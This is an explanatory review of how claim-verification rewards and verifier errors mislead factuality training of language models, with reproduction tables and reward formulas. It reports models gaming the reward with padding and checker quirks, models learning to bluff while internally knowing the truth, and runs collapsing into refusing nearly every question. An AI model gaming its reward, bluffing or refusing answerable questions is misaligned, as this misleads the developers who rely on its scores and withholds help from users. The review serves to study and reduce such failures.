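Measurement errors can mislead training in two ways. A developer may rely on a distorted score to choose a training method or to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to release. The score may also serve as the reward, in which case training reinforces whatever raises it, including answers that score well only because of measurement errors. A developer who picked the wrong model can retest the candidates, but a model that has learned to exploit the score usually needs retraining.

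### From preference pairs to online rewards

Researchers first used claim scores in training to build preference pairs. In FactTune, which Katherine Tian and colleagues published in 2024, the model writes several responses to each prompt and FActScore scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better-scoring response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. FLAME, from the same year, works similarly, but Amatya and colleagues note that it ranks responses by factual precision only when the prompt asks for facts. For other prompts, it ranks them by how well they follow instructions.

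Both methods train on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. This limits how far a model can exploit a scoring error, because it learns only from responses that an earlier model wrote. The pairs can still teach a model that shorter is better, because accurate responses leave out false statements and so tend to be shorter. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore paired only responses whose lengths differed by at most 10%.

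Online reinforcement learning removes the limit. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch, so a behavior that was rare at first can quickly become common if it raises the score.

The pipeline also has to be fast enough for this kind of training. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which is far too slow. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running the extraction, search and verification calls in parallel.

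### A reward with three terms

Their method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, uses this reward:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

S and T are again the numbers of supported and extracted claims. W is 1 if a language model judges the response better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

Each term is meant to block a shortcut. The first is factual precision, slightly adjusted. Precision alone favours short answers, so the second term rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each extra claim counts for less. But a model can add detail that doesn't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" and the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to discourage such answers.

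The first term rewards such padding even with λ = 0. A response with 10 of 20 claims supported scores 10/21, or 0.48. Adding ten true filler claims raises this to 20/31, or 0.65. If the judge then prefers the reference response, the reward drops by only 0.10 with μ = 0.1, the weight in the main published model. Five true filler claims would offset that loss.

The published experiments used different combinations of terms to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The results are averages over six sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged the win rates.

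| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance, so their main model was trained without a separate detail term. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims.

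A developer who looked only at claim scores would have picked the version trained for precision and detail. It has the highest precision in the table and nine more supported claims than the chosen model, yet the judge preferred it to the untrained model only 36.9% of the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that general, true statements that had little to do with the question had inflated both numbers. Training had exploited the same scores that the developer would have used to choose a model.

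The DPO baseline is a milder case. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the chosen model's, but its win rate was 37.8%.

### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues tested whether gains like these hold up when someone else trains the models. They first rebuilt five methods, each in close to its original set-up, and none reproduced in full.

| Method | Published result | Result when rebuilt |
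|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 points above ordinary training on biographies, with a 51.2% win rate | 2.6 points, with a 37.7% win rate |
| FactAlign | F1@100 rises by 24.8 points | F1@100 falls by 2.6 points, with part of the training data missing |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted short questions rises from 1.9% to 4.6% | Rises from 2.0% to 5.7%, with far more refusals |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision rises from 25.9% to 47.1% | Rises from 35.8% to 36.9% |
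| FAITH | Precision rises by 1.2 points without its retrieval stage | Rises by 0.3 points |

They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same prompts with the same verifier. The next table gives the results for 490 biographies. The last column leaves out claims that a language model judged irrelevant.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims only |
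|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.036 |

On biographies, the only meaningful and statistically significant gain was FactGRPO's 0.017 in the last column. FAITH's precision on relevant claims was also significantly higher than the untrained model's, but only because FAITH wrote so little. No method improved significantly on general factual instructions or on either of two sets of short questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

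FAITH's top precision could mislead a developer because its biographies averaged only three words, but the reward didn't shorten them. The average fell from 274 words to three during the supervised stage, when the model learned from short answers to quiz-like questions, and the reinforcement learning that followed left it unchanged. The error would be in how someone might interpret the score, and reporting the number of claims beside it would reveal how little the model had written.

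Amatya and colleagues plotted FactGRPO's reward and found that it rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, which they call reward hacking. The plot shows that padding was rewarded, but there is less evidence that training taught the model to pad. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the models that wrote at length, and the model made fewer claims than it had before training. It may not have trained long enough to learn to pad.

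A further test scored every model's responses with every method's reward. Of the trained models, only FactAlign and FactGRPO scored highest on the reward they were trained on, and FactGRPO did so only because the other models' responses failed its format check. The untrained model scored higher than FLAME on FLAME's own reward.

### Why the failed reproductions don't refute the originals

The reproduction of FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. It trained only LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights fixed, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues updated the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so we can't learn much from the result about what happens when training raises the reward by more. Amatya and colleagues also describe their run as a test of a tenth of the training budget rather than of the method.

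The other reproductions have gaps too. FLAME's original reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes. Their reproduction of FAITH lacked the final retrieval stage and used only about a tenth of the original prompts for reinforcement learning. They trained each method once on the common benchmark, so the variation between runs is unknown. They also asked the five groups of authors about discrepancies between the papers and the released code, but only one group had replied by the time of writing.

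Another group did find a gain. *Only Say What You Know* reran VeriScore-based reinforcement learning as a baseline for its own method. Averaged over five benchmarks, the VeriScore F1 of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0. The same training did not improve two small Qwen3 models (60.6 to 59.9 and 65.6 to 65.2) and improved a larger one slightly (67.5 to 69.2). Since a competing paper has no obvious reason to inflate its baselines' scores, the Llama result is decent evidence that the original gain was at least partly real, on the metric used for training. The gain seems to depend a good deal on the model and the training details.

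The reproduction shows that a developer with a modest budget who adopted any of these methods because of its published numbers would probably have been disappointed. The choice of evidence source alone would have determined whether FactGRPO appeared to help or hurt.

### When verifier errors are harmless to learning

Measurement errors do little harm to training decisions when they occur at the same rate in every response. As in model comparisons, constant error rates shrink the gaps between scores but keep their order, so the better response still scores higher on average.

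GRPO uses only each reward's difference from the group's average, so smaller differences slow learning without changing its direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in mathematics and coding, and found that experiments broadly agree with this theory. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. In one exception, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were wrong.

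Errors that depend on how a response is written are more dangerous, because the model controls its own writing. The earlier verifier gave a score of 66% when 80% of claims were actually supported. If the model phrases the same facts more like the sources, and the verifier then accepts 95% of the supported claims instead of 80%, the score rises to 78% with no change in accuracy. To gain those 12 points by being more accurate, the model would have to raise the share of supported claims from 80% to 97%. Copying the sources' wording is much easier, so training is likely to teach that instead.

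Experiments with planted errors show how severely a faulty checker can distort training. When a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a planted error that occurred only half the time, because the reward for doing so was too low. In another study in the review, a language model judge favored phrases that sound like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

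VeriScore's known mistakes are mostly of the opposite kind, rejecting claims it should accept. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, it was nearly always right to accept a claim but often wrong to reject one. A verifier that rejects too much is harder to exploit than one that accepts too much, but models still learn to work around it. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because the checker was rejecting correct answers in English. A model trained on web-search verification could similarly learn to omit true but poorly documented facts, which would make its answers look more accurate while giving readers less information.

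The extractor can cause the same problem. Random differences between runs will mostly average out over thousands of prompts. But if an extractor consistently gets six claims from a list of safe facts and only one from a sentence that contains a risky fact, the model could learn to list safe facts and put risky ones in sentences like that.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested errors of this kind against a reward known to be exact. It used decisions governed by written policies, where software could check both the decision and the reasons for it. It tested seven faulty verifiers, each with a flaw in one stage of the reward, such as tolerating extraction noise or checking only the outcome. A verifier that used a sufficiency measure in place of the full check lowered the model's true reward in every replication, though not always significantly.

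### What a better verifier can't fix

A reward that counts supported claims can encourage padding even if the verifier makes no errors. If a response about Leon Wildes contains forty true facts about immigration law, a perfect verifier will mark all forty as supported, and the reward will count them even though they aren't about him.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained models on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, or list of criteria, written for it. A language model decided which criteria each response met. They used a reference panel of three stronger models only for evaluation.

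With a weak verifier, training increasingly exploited the verifier's mistakes. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the false credits came from the verifier accepting responses that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. A claim verifier could make the same mistake with "born in Kiel in 1921" by accepting it when only the place or the year is correct.

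The weak verifier's score also failed to identify the best checkpoint. It kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's score peaked in the middle. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer relying on the training reward would have released the last checkpoint, which was worse than an earlier one.

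The strong verifier solved most of that problem, but training with it still produced a model that was worse by some standards. Judges who saw the medical rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same kind who didn't see them preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

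Factual precision has the opposite gap because it penalizes unsupported statements but does not reward completeness. In both cases, the model improved at what the reward measured, so a more accurate verifier would only have helped it do so more efficiently.

### When does a guess pay?

The reward also determines how sure a model has to be before it states something. Suppose the model could add one more claim to a response, and the claim has probability q of receiving the label "supported". Adding it raises the expected value of the first term in the FactGRPO reward when

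q > S/(1 + T)

The right-hand side is the response's current value. With 10 of 20 claims supported, it is 0.48, so a guess with a 50% chance of being supported is worth including. With 18 of 20, it is 0.86, and only fairly safe claims are worth including. Adding a detail term with λ = 0.1 lowers the 0.48 threshold to 0.40.

The problem is worst when the model knows nothing about the subject. A response with no claims has S = 0 and T = 0, so an invented claim with any chance of support beats "I don't know who that is". The judge in the third term might score the honest admission higher, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

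Hedging could help, depending on how the extractor treats it. If the extractor skips sentences that begin "I think", a model can mention a doubtful fact without risk and will tend to state flatly only the claims above the threshold, which would be a reasonable approximation to honesty. If the extractor drops the hedge and keeps the claim, "I think" doesn't affect the reward, so training gives the model no reason to write it.

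The threshold for answering is easier to set for short questions. If the reward is c for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong answer, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (a − w)/(c − w).

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 (KnowRL) | 67% |
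| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

*TruthRL* (2025) compared the first two schemes. The model almost stopped abstaining when a wrong answer scored no lower than an abstention, but it continued to abstain on some questions when wrong answers were penalized. *TIAR* (2026) argues that a fixed threshold of 50% ignores how difficult the questions are, and adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question based on the model's success rate on it.

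### Collapse into refusal

In practice, models often overshoot the threshold. *KARL* (2026) traces the problem to the first steps of training, when many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Each of these groups pushes the model towards abstaining, and before long it abstains on everything. All the responses in a group then earn the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and the model can't go back to answering the questions it could have answered.

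A small change in the reward can sharply change how often a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) kept the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. The trained models answered nearly every question when the abstention reward was −1, but the share they answered dropped abruptly at −0.9, even though abstaining then had the higher expected reward only when their chance of being right was below 5%. Raising the reward further, to 0, made little difference. Developers therefore can't rely on this reward to produce a chosen rate of abstention.

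Amatya and colleagues got very different refusal rates using KnowRL's reward. Four of their training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. A fifth, with a preliminary supervised stage and a lower learning rate, ended with the model refusing 0.2%. All five runs used the same reward formula, so a model's refusal rate may reflect training choices such as the learning rate as well as its honesty.

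A model that refuses questions it can't answer is being honest, but one that refuses everything also hides what it knows, and a score that leaves out refusals won't show this loss. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours rewarding correct answers and, with a smaller weight, stated confidence that matches the results. This lets the model express doubt without refusing to answer.

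### When training teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the opposite failure in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker tests. A valid input earns a reward of r, and the answer "correct" earns b without any check. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average, where p is the model's success rate at finding bugs.

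The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest when pr is greater than b. If r = 1 and p = 0.7, a reward of 0.8 for an unchecked "correct" should teach the model to bluff. Across seven conditions, which also included logic problems and abstention on school mathematics, no run with pr above b ended in collapse. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at honest attempts during training, which raised p before bluffing became dominant. A larger reward for honesty isn't always better, because when pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

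On the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activations of the models that had learned to bluff. Before training, they had fitted a simple classifier that used these activations to tell true cases from false ones. After the collapse, the classifier still ranked the cases correctly in 92% to 99% of pairs, although the model had almost stopped giving the honest answer. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the result is closer to lying, as the MASK benchmark defines it, than to ordinary error.

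A standard claim pipeline is partly protected against this, because it counts claims without evidence as unsupported and gives them no credit. The protection fails when the verifier accepts claims too easily, and it doesn't cover statements that the extractor skips, such as a false report of which sources the model consulted.

### Relevance checks and all-or-nothing rewards

In the published experiments, FactGRPO's relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. A stricter gate would count only relevant claims as supported. In the earlier example, ten irrelevant additions would then lower the first term from 0.48 to 10/31, or 0.32, so padding would no longer be rewarded. However, existing relevance filters often remove relevant claims, and a model would learn to avoid making those claims too. CORE filters out trivial and repeated claims,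 which prevents padding with them but doesn't test whether a claim answers the question.

A judge's rating of overall quality is a poor substitute for a claim score. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model with such a rating as the only reward, and the model's share of incorrect claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

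They propose an all-or-nothing reward instead. A verifier compares the whole response with the retrieved documents, without splitting it into claims, and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Adding true statements therefore can't make up for a false one. On Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims fell to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a VeriScore reward. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9, while VeriScore training lowered it to 42.2. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

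Such a reward discourages guessing, but it also discourages every other uncertain claim. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of passing, a response with 20 claims earns the reward 36% of the time, and one with five claims earns it 77% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw very short, uninformative answers when they used a weak penalty for drifting from the original model. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. The model keeps answering largely because of that penalty, since the reward is just as high for "I don't know" as for a correct answer.

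A check that looks only for contradictions also passes an invented detail about an obscure person if no document mentions it. The biography results suggest that the model didn't exploit this weakness much, perhaps because the training set excluded prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had less success with a stricter version of the reward, which gave 1 only if every sentence had support. They compared it with a reward for covering the points on a rubric, and with a mixture of support (weight 0.5), coverage (0.4) and a relevance judgment (0.1). These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

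| Reward | Responses with full support | Rubric coverage | Claims | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The mixture was better than the untrained model on every measure, though it gave up most of the gain in support. The coverage test slightly favors the mixture, because its rubrics are of the same kind as those in the reward. The creative-writing results don't have that problem, and they point the same way. Together, the two studies suggest that all-or-nothing rewards are useful for removing errors as long as a strong penalty for drift or a reward for coverage keeps the model from saying less and less.

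### Evaluating with a different pipeline

A developer can catch some exploitation by testing the model with a pipeline that wasn't used in training. How much this catches depends on how much the two pipelines differ. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to extract and verify claims for the reward, then evaluated with VeriScore's original extractor and verifier. This guards against quirks of a particular verifier, but both pipelines count true filler as supported. The padding showed up in the separate win rate instead.

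A separate judge can have the same weakness as the judge used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the independent judge as well, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test. The evaluation needs to measure something different from the training reward, such as whether the response covers what a good answer should contain, or whether a person finds it more useful. Developers should also use this evaluation to choose the checkpoint, since the training reward may never show when to stop training.

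Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. An audit done only at the start can miss errors that the model later learns to trigger. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses audits to correct the training itself, which reduced reward hacking and raised correctness in a simplified learning problem.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check their results, citing the cost, which Min and colleagues estimate at about $4 per response. At that price, auditing 100 responses before training and 100 after would cost about $800. Their training used 40 high-end graphics processors and another 32 to calculate the reward, so the audit would have been one of the cheaper parts of the project.
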